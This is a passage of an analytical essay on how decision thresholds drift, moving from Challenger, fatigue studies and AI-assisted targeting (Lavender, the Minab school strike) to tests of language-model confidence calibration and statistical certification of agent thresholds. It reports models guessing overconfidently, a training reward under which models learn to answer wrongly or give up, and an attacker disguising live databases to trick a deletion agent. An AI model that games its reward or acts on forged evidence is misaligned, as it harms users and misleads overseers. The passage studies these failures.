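The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, which she named the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In 1981, after the space shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion. The engineers studied the damage and concluded that the seal had enough margin, and the next flights returned safely. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. On a cold morning in January 1986, seals failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

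People depart from a standard, usually for a sensible reason. When no harm follows, they take this as evidence that the departure is safe, and it becomes the standard for judging the next departure. Vaughan stresses that the engineers mostly followed NASA's review procedures, so an auditor looking for broken rules would have found little.

The error is in the second step, because an absence of harm is weak evidence of safety when harm is rare. A hundred uneventful uses are only 1.1 times as likely with a perfectly safe shortcut as with one that causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight, a record compatible with a failure rate as high as 12%.

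A common criticism of both accounts is that they were fitted to a disaster after it had happened. Almost every organisation departs from its written procedures, and many of the departures are improvements, which is why employees can bring a firm to a halt by following every rule. Anyone who works backwards from a crash will therefore always find a shortcut to blame. To show that drift causes accidents, researchers would also have to measure it in organisations that had no accident, and neither book does. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected instead that Vaughan's emphasis on culture plays down the power of managers who wanted the launch to go ahead.

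Vaughan's account is less exposed to hindsight than most, since she relied heavily on documents written before the accident. Experiments also give some support to the second step. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge a manager whose spacecraft project had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk. The experiments show that people learn the wrong lesson from near misses, but they do not measure how often this leads a whole organisation to disaster.

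### Time pressure and fatigue in the laboratory

Time pressure can lower a threshold within minutes. In Roger Ratcliff and Jeffrey Rouder's 1998 experiments, people judged the brightness of patterns and were told to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. Their answers and response times fitted a model in which hurrying reduces the amount of evidence a person collects before answering, which is like moving the boundaries in Wald's sequential test closer together. Babette Rae and colleagues (2014) found that an emphasis on speed also made the evidence worse. Hurry can therefore cause cut-off drift and evidence drift together.

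Firing slightly early can greatly increase the risk of error. Suppose 1% of radar tracks are hostile aircraft, and each sweep triples the odds that a particular track is hostile. That track is 96% likely to be hostile after seven sweeps but only 71% likely after five, so a hurried crew that fires two sweeps early raises its chance of error from 4% to 29%.

Fatigue seems to work differently. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, 36 trained military personnel searched sonar images of the sea floor at intervals during 24 hours without sleep. They marked suspicious objects and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. An automatic aid circled possible targets in three of the four sessions, including the last two, at 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m.

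| | Rested, with the aid | After 24 hours awake, with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 82% | 73% |
| Average confidence in false alarms | 2.11 | 2.46 |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 73 minutes |

There was little change in confidence in correct detections or in the measures of discriminability and bias. The tired participants did the task about as well as before, but their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their calls were right. Navies use these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. If a commander sends divers to everything rated 3 or higher, the divers will probably inspect more rocks when the sonar operators have had a sleepless night, even though the commander's rule is the same.

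The false alarm rates look high mainly because the study counted as correct rejections only the objects that participants explicitly marked as something else, and left out the many rocks they rightly ignored. Participants were always most tired in the fourth session, so practice rather than tiredness may have made them more confident, just as it may have made them faster. The evidence for the rise in confidence was moderate. Nobody worked without the aid while tired, so the study can't show whether the aid helped or hurt by then.

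In the shooting experiment described earlier, soldiers fired at about as many wrong figures when mentally tired as when rested. Mental fatigue from a task differs from a night without sleep, but neither study supports the idea that tired people simply become trigger-happy.

### Lavender

Armies can also put pressure on a threshold by demanding more targets. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to rate how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The magazine relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its general use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly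 to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. It may not have held, because the length of the list depended on how high a rating the army required, and lowering that rating reduces accuracy by adding the people whose identification is least certain. One officer's account, if accurate, shows the cut-off drifting under pressure. The officer described attacking people with lower ratings on days when those with higher ratings had run out, while superiors demanded more targets.

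Confirming that the target is a man is weak evidence that he is a fighter. Nearly all fighters are men, but so are about half of civilians. The check therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2 at best. It catches a case where a fighter's phone has passed to his wife, but not one where it has passed to his brother.

The army denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. Kahn and colleagues also think reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

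Those two accounts are compatible on the main point, because commanders may have chosen the required confidence and some officers may still have rushed their checks. But if commanders did choose it, the threshold was a policy rather than drift. This affects who answers for the errors, since somebody has to defend a decision to accept that one name in ten is wrong, whereas an army can blame drift on habit and workload.

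### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

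The US target database still listed the building as military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a software tool that wasn't linked to the database. Analysts then reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the entry. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up, so the age of the imagery alone can't explain the mistake. Someone must also have failed to look for the wall or to see what it meant.

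Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The targeting software also had built-in alerts. Sources told CNN that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this led directly to the strike on the Minab school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

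Evidence in a file can become less reliable as it ages. Suppose 2% of military sites change their use each year. An entry that was certainly right when an analyst made it is about 87% likely to be right after seven years and 82% after ten. The entry itself does not change, so an officer who reads it may feel as sure as the analyst did.

The pace of the war made checking harder. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000. If 99.9% of the entries on a target list are correct, 1,000 strikes will hit one wrong site on average and 13,000 will hit 13, even if nobody's standards slip. Maven also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that an Army corps using it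 needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and stale imagery. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to Dataconomy, Palantir executive Louis Mosley has said that responsibility lies with the armed forces that use Maven. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Oman Observer says it does not directly create targets.

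The human and technical explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The wrong entry was years old, and people had failed to correct it. Semafor notes that a reviewer who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Software that turns such an entry into a strike within minutes removes the time someone might have used to compare it with a current photograph. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

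Staff cuts may have contributed, but the evidence is indirect. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), published ten days after the strike, reported that the Pentagon had ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. The programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. They were judging American operations in general, before the investigation's findings were released, so their view doesn't establish that the missing staff would have caught this entry.

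The claims about ignored alerts, old imagery and reliance on AI all rest on what unnamed officials told reporters. The White House confirmed on 10 March that investigations were under way and said the Pentagon would publish a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November. President Trump has said that the strike was not "on purpose", and the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. If the unnamed officials are right about the alerts, then in Minab, as with Lavender, someone in authority chose to accept weaker evidence, at least for a time.

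### Detecting drift with seeded cases

The most direct test for drift is to slip cases with known answers into the normal workload. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, and the hidden mammograms described earlier worked the same way. Such tests can reveal high error rates that go unnoticed in routine work because nobody knows the right answers.

Weapons inserted as test cases measure only misses, and they may also make screeners more willing to raise an alarm. In laboratory baggage-search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback led people to miss fewer rare targets afterwards but raise more false alarms. For an action like firing a missile, where the main danger is a false alarm, the test cases should include many harmless objects.

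Ordinary harmless cases are an inefficient test of a strict threshold. In the ship example, a crew that follows the 80% rule would fire at one or two of 500 harmless tracks, and a crew with cut-off drift would fire at about nine. If the navy investigated every crew that fired at five or more, it would catch the drifting crew about 95% of the time and wrongly suspect the careful one about 1% of the time. The navy could learn as much from a few borderline tracks, chosen so that a careful crew would be about 65% sure the target was hostile, because the careful crew should hold its fire every time while the drifting crew would usually shoot.

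Recorded tracks can't reveal evidence drift because they come from sensors that were working. To detect it, the navy has to fly one of its own aircraft past the ship and see what appears on the screen. A company could insert a few bad requests among those from an AI agent to test whether the staff who approve them have begun to approve everything as they gain experience.

### Logging near misses

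Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a log of them could reveal drift earlier. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers report their own mistakes. The reports have uncovered many hazards, but they are voluntary, so a rise in their number may mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more pilots are reporting. Dillon and Tinsley's results also suggest that people who see a lucky escape as a success won't think to report it.

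Automatic logs avoid both problems. A targeting system could record every alert that someone overrides, how old the evidence was and how long the review took, whether or not anything went wrong. A rising override rate would then be visible before the first wrongful strike. The US military seems to be some way from keeping such logs. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the military said it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, so it can't compare error rates with and without AI.

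A log also doesn't help if nobody is allowed to read it. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article relaying CNN's reporting, states that commanders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July. Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still launching strikes. One source said that the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Whatever the reason for the delay, the people choosing the next targets could not learn from the mistake.

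### Fixed review dates

Setting a fixed date to check a target entry, a sensor or a rule deals with slow decay, which people can miss because it has no obvious moment when they would notice it. Evidence from medicine suggests that a reminder alone won't do much. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the overrides were reasonable because the warnings were trivial, but the habit of clicking past trivial warnings can carry over to serious ones.

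The alternative is to block the action until someone has done the check. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomized trial with a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing two drugs together that interact badly. Doctors gave up the prescription after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the alerts in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it urgently.

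Delaying a strike by a day will rarely do much harm if the building has been on a target list for ten years, so an expired entry should be unusable until an analyst has looked at a current image. But preventing a ship from firing at an incoming missile because its radar inspection is a week overdue could result in the ship being sunk.

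## Tests of AI models: whether stated confidence can carry a threshold

A computer can block an old target entry by its date alone, but a rule such as "delete only if 99.9% sure" needs a measure of confidence. The easiest measure to get from an AI model is what researchers call verbal confidence, the percentage the model gives when asked how sure it is. Researchers also use token probability, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer while producing them, but some commercial models don't reveal it. The tests below are of question answering, where a wrong answer does no damage and the model can decline to answer instead of holding fire.

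### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers give a model questions with known answers and sort its answers into bins by confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

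Suppose a software agent looks at 1,000 databases and gives its confidence that each one is disposable.

| Stated confidence | Databases | Share that are disposable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 | 56% | 1 point |
| 75% | 380 | 74% | 1 point |
| 95% | 20 | 70% | 25 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 1 + 0.38 × 1 + 0.02 × 25, or about 1.5 percentage points, which is very low. If the agent may delete a database only when it is at least 95% sure, it acts only on the 20 databases in the bottom row, and six of those are live, when we would expect one. The ECE is low because it mostly reflects the 980 databases that the agent leaves alone.

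Overconfidence is especially likely at the top of the scale because a high threshold selects the cases in which stated confidence is too high. Suppose each of an agent's identifications is 80% likely to be right, but its stated confidence varies from 65% to 95%, with an average of 80%. The identifications that meet a 95% threshold are still only 80% likely to be right.

A well-calibrated model can still give confidence figures that are useless for deciding which answers to trust. For example, a model that gives 50% for every answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% when confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 100% when it separates them perfectly. The Brier score, the average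 squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. The conference paper *BAS* proposes a measure better suited to setting a threshold, which adds up the gains and losses from acting on the model's confidence across a range of thresholds.

### When 95% means 70%, or 16%

A 95% threshold makes sense if deleting a live database is 19 times as bad as leaving a test database in place. But if the agent is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, 30% of the databases it deletes at that confidence will be live, instead of 5%. If leaving a test database in place counts as 1 unit of harm, each of these deletions has an expected harm of 0.3 × 19 = 5.7, about eight times the 0.7 expected from leaving the database alone.

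If the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy is stable, a company can correct for it by replacing each stated figure with the share of cases the agent gets right at that figure. But if the highest figure the agent gives is 95%, and it is right only 70% of the time at that figure, no case qualifies for deletion.

A well-calibrated figure can also become wrong when the agent moves somewhere new. Suppose a company tests an agent on a set of databases of which half are disposable, and finds that it is right 95% of the time when it gives 95%. At even prior odds, a probability of 95% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. The company then uses the agent on systems where only 1% of databases are disposable, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If the agent gives the same figure for the same evidence, the true probability is

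19 / (19 + 99) ≈ 16%

About 84% of the deletions at that figure would now be mistakes. To reach a true probability of 95%, the agent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99 = 1,881 and would have to state 99.95% confidence, which it can't do if it reports only whole percentages.

The ship's crew that wrongly believed half its tracks were hostile made the same mistake. The agent's case is harder to notice because nobody has to believe anything false. The old base rate is built into the figures, and the original test results are still correct for the original mix of databases. The company can adjust the figures to the new base rate if it knows that rate and the evidence from each kind of database still looks the same.

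### Whether models act on their confidence

A company might prefer to tell the model its threshold and let the model apply it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase test of this, using 1,000 four-choice factual questions. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the models' token probabilities.

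GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% right. Its raw probabilities were much too extreme, so the researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The best constant on separate questions was 4.1, which brought the ECE down to 4.6 percentage points. The correction does not change the ranking of answers by confidence, so the AUROC stays at 90%.

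In the second phase, the models could decline to answer, and the prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. If the AUROC held on these questions and the scores were normally distributed, keeping the same number of answers but choosing those with the highest token probabilities should have raised accuracy to about 94%. GPT-4o therefore seems to have used only a small part of the information in its token probabilities when deciding whether to decline.

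The third phase tested whether confidence causes the model's decision to answer or decline. The researchers changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision, but it doesn't show that the confidence is accurate. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it answered more questions.

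In the last phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than T% sure, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o decline more often, as they should. A model that followed the instruction exactly would be equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence equalled T. For GPT-4o, the researchers' fitted curve puts that point at roughly

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

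The formula gives about 46% for 80% confidence, meaning that GPT-4o declined half the time at that confidence even when the instruction asked for only 46%. At 100% confidence, the formula gives 82%, so an instruction to be 90% sure would lead the model to decline most of the answers it was certain of.

The change from answering to declining was gradual, however. The same curve implies that GPT-4o would still answer about 4% of the time when its confidence was 50% and the instruction required 90%. That may be acceptable for trivia, but for deletions the company should have ordinary software compare the confidence figure with the threshold and block the action if it is too low, because software will apply the same cut-off every time.

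Among the other models, a one-point rise in confidence offset 1.05 points of threshold in a DeepSeek model but only 0.66 points in Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that worked best. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. The experiment therefore shows that some models can use a stated threshold with a suitable prompt, but not how common the ability is.

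### Whether models respond to the cost of an error

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a penalty for wrong answers instead of a confidence threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure if the penalty is 10, and 99% sure if it is 100.

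The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty was. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores by penalty size. For the last column, the researchers themselves applied the best threshold to each model's stated confidence.

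| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 58 points | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 48 points | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 84 points | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | 47 points | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

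Enforcing the threshold improved the scores of all ten models, but on these questions they still did worse than a model that never answered, which would have scored zero. Their stated confidence was far too high, and a correct threshold can't make up for that.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that models fail to act on confidence figures that are often useful. That describes GPT-5 nano well. In the decisions that didn't fit its stated confidence, that confidence was on average about 45 points from the threshold. For GPT-4.1 mini the average distance was only about 7 points, so its main problem was stating about 90% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. This may also explain why the models' decisions seemed to fit their confidence at penalties of up to 5 but abruptly stopped fitting at 10. If a model always answers and always states about 90% confidence, its decisions fit the rule until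 the threshold passes 90%.

The two experiments contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they presented the threshold differently. Kumaran and colleagues stated it as a percentage, in a prompt they knew could make the models decline, while Wang and colleagues left the models to work it out from the penalty. A company that wants a model to be 99% sure should therefore specify 99% rather than describe how bad a mistake would be, and should check that the instruction has an effect. Neither experiment included any of the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

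*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a deeper reason to distrust the stated figure. Verbal confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After a statistical adjustment, the remaining verbal confidence still tracked commitment but had almost no relation to correctness. The main result also held in four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness.

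If this is right, a threshold on stated confidence is partly circular. A company that asks an agent how sure it is before letting it delete a database may mostly learn how ready the agent is to delete it. Token probabilities, where available, are a better starting point, but they don't solve the problem. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of confidence on four models and nine sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. Depending on the model, thresholds on token probability led to the right choice between answering and declining in 48 to 61% of cases, and thresholds on stated confidence did so in 49 to 59%. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly would score 60% by never declining.

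Their alternative has the model reconstruct the question from its written reasoning alone, rather than state its confidence, and declines if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. This made the right choice in 70 to 76% of cases. A similar check might catch an agent whose reasoning is about a different database from the one the engineer named, although nobody has shown that it works for actions.

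### Prompts and training as remedies

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve these decisions with a better prompt. In it, they asked the model for a confidence figure, told it the points for each outcome and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so the model should have answered when it was at least 70% sure. When the model declined, the researchers made it guess to see whether declining had avoided a mistake.

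On 14,267 questions, many about obscure facts, the prompt cut the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. The model answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. Ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top did slightly better, with 32% wrong. The prompt did better than ranking on the other two models in the main comparison, a small Gemini and a small Llama.

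Changing the announced points had some effect on GPT-5 mini's behaviour, but nobody could have calculated its threshold for answering from them. In a version of the prompt without the principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have raised the threshold from 70% to above 99%, but the share of wrong answers among those given stayed at about 42%. A reward of 40 points for declining cut that share to 28.5%. Since a right answer could earn at most 1 point, the best strategy was then never to answer, yet the reported rates imply that the model still answered about 43% of the questions.

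A prompt also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. On a harder set of questions, GPT-5 mini was wrong in 87% of the answers it gave, with or without the full prompt.

Training can change the confidence figures themselves. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained three small open models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Rewarding only right answers left the models overconfident, since a confident mistake scored no worse than a hesitant one. The researchers compared this with rewards that also depend on the stated confidence c. One family of rewards uses

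right answer: 1 − k × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −k × c²

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. With k = 1, the best average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by trying to be right. With k = 2, it is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. The model can then do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero, which gets a reward of zero.

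The table shows how the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B changed. The researchers had removed, at random, two of the source texts that came with the reading questions.

| Reward | Easy reading questions | Hard reading questions | Easy maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| k = 1 | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| k = 2 | 53% | 10% | 0% |

With k = 1, the model kept nearly all its accuracy, and its confidence was well calibrated on a different set of maths problems. With k = 2, it gave up on hard questions more often than on easy ones, and it gave up completely on the maths questions in the table. By the end of training, some models that had learned to give up answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

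An agent with that habit would be perfectly calibrated but do no work. For irreversible actions, a mild version of the habit might be welcome. Tan and colleagues also describe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly. The evidence comes from models with two to four billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how well these rewards work in the much larger models that companies use as agents. Training on one mix of questions also doesn't ensure that stated confidence stays accurate when the base rate changes.

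### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own benchmarks, measures how often leading models guess on factual questions when they don't know the answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases and GPT-6.2 Sol in 55%. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

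The firm calls this a hallucination rate, but it differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest, always wrongly. About 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. If a second model knows only 40% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest, about 14% of the answers it gives are wrong. The gap between the models is about 6 percentage points by this measure, compared with 48 by the guessing rate.

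In signal detection theory, the guessing rate is a false alarm rate. To tell whether a model guesses because it poorly distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't (discriminability) or because its threshold for answering is low, a tester would also need the share of known answers the model withholds. Still, the guessing rate ranges from 4% to 59% among strong models, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will hold back more often when it should.

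Benchmarks may encourage some of this guessing. Accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the firm's overall index, and not guessing counts for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, one more guess raises its index score on average when that guess is more than about 67% likely to be right. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz but far too low for deleting customer records.

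### Choosing a threshold from test data

A company can use the confidence figure without believing it, by treating it as a score. It can run the agent on cases with known answers and measure how often the agent is wrong when the score is above a given cut-off. Those cases must not have been used to train the agent or choose the cut-off.

A small test may go well by luck, so the company needs an upper bound on the true error rate as well as the observed rate. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact method for calculating this bound in 1934. If the agent acts n times and makes k errors, the bound is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur at least 5% of the time. The company can then have 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

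With no errors, the calculation is short. An agent with an error rate of ε gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3 / ε

After n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 / n, which is called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials if the agent makes no errors, about 4,700 if it makes one, and about 6,300 if it makes two.

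Only cases in which the agent acts count as trials. If its confidence reaches the threshold in one case out of 50, the company needs about 150,000 cases to see 3,000 actions.

The bound also holds only for a single cut-off chosen in advance. A company that tries 101 cut-offs, from 0% to 100%, and keeps the one that looks best has 101 chances to find one that looks good by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs. Showing an error rate below 0.1% at one of them then takes about 7,600 error-free trials instead of 3,000.

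Zong and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, using a fifth of their questions to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it.

| Highest error rate allowed | Confidence required | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no cut-off passed | 0% | – |
| 20% | 94% | 16% | 14% |
| 30% | 74% | 43% | 24% |
| 40% | 26% | 58% | 34% |

The method's guarantee held in every row, but it couldn't certify any cut-off at an error rate of 10%, which is a hundred times the rate in the deletion example. The researchers attribute this to the sample size and the strict correction. They also tried a less wasteful procedure that starts at several strict cut-offs chosen in advance, loosens each step by step and stops at the first failure. It accepted slightly more answers in some cases but also certified no cut-off at 10%.

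Designers of agents sometimes skip the correction. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use upper bounds to decide when a team of AI agents can leave out a checking step. They acknowledge that their bounds do not cover the search over thresholds, so they report errors on fresh cases separately. That is sensible, but quoting the original bound as a guarantee would overstate it.

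Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the correction by promising something different. It limits the average loss per case. Suppose a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 1 and everything else, including holding back, as 0. The company runs the agent on n cases with known answers and chooses the lowest cut-off at which

(number of wrong deletions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

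where α is the highest acceptable rate. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case goes wrong. The method works because raising the cut-off can never add a wrong deletion. It promises that the chance of a wrong deletion in the next case is at most α, averaged over all the test samples the company might have drawn.

For α = 0.1%, the company needs at least 999 cases, far fewer than 3,000, but the guarantee is weaker. It does not give 95% confidence about the specific cut-off the company chooses, and it limits wrong deletions as a share of all cases, not as a share of deletions. With 5,000 cases, the rule allows four wrong deletions. If the agent deleted only 50 databases in the test, those four are 8% of its deletions, and the exact upper bound on that share is about 17%. Someone whose records are at risk will care about the rate per deletion, so a company that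 uses conformal risk control should report wrong deletions both per case and per deletion.

### When the guarantee lapses

All these guarantees assume that the next case comes from the same pool as the test cases. Statisticians call a departure from this assumption "distribution shift". The base rate may change, as in the example where 95% became 16%. An update may also change the model, as happened between the DeepSeek generations in *AgentAbstain*. Even rewording the prompt could cause a shift. As part of its Decision Index, Artificial Analysis tests whether a model makes the same decision when the options are moved or reworded. A company could test its own instructions the same way before relying on an old threshold.

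Like the navy's cap on false alarms, a limit on the share of live databases that the agent deletes still holds if the base rate changes. But showing that this share is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 live databases in the test. The limit also fails if live databases start to look different, for example because a new customer names them in an unusual way. To guard against such differences, Xu and colleagues require a threshold to pass separately on each source of test data. This helps with variation similar to what is already in the data, but it can't cover a source that nobody has sampled.

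An adversary is a worse problem than ordinary change because he chooses the cases. A test on 3,000 ordinary requests shows that mistakes are rare among such requests, but not that they are hard to cause. Someone who wants a live database destroyed can give it a name like those of the test databases the agent has been deleting, much as an enemy aircraft might copy a friendly IFF code. The agent will then be highly confident because of evidence the attacker supplied. If 1% of requests are attacks and half of them succeed, an agent that errs on 0.1% of ordinary requests will err on about 0.6% of all requests, six times the certified rate. An attacker who finds a method that works every time can also repeat it. The company needs evidence that the attacker can't easily forge, such as a record of which programs have used the database.

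The number of trials also matters less than how different they are. A company can replay old requests on copies of its databases, but 3,000 variations on 30 requests are not 3,000 independent trials. A correlation of only 0.01 between outcomes reduces 3,000 trials to the equivalent of about 97 independent ones, by the earlier formula for copies of a model. Waiting for real deletions is statistically safer but slow. At ten a week, collecting 3,000 would take almost six years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

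## Tests and records of AI agents facing irreversible actions

Real deletions are too few and too risky to learn from, so researchers test agents in simulated systems, where an agent can delete records or transfer millions of dollars without hurting anyone. Unlike the quizzes in the previous section, these tests record what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

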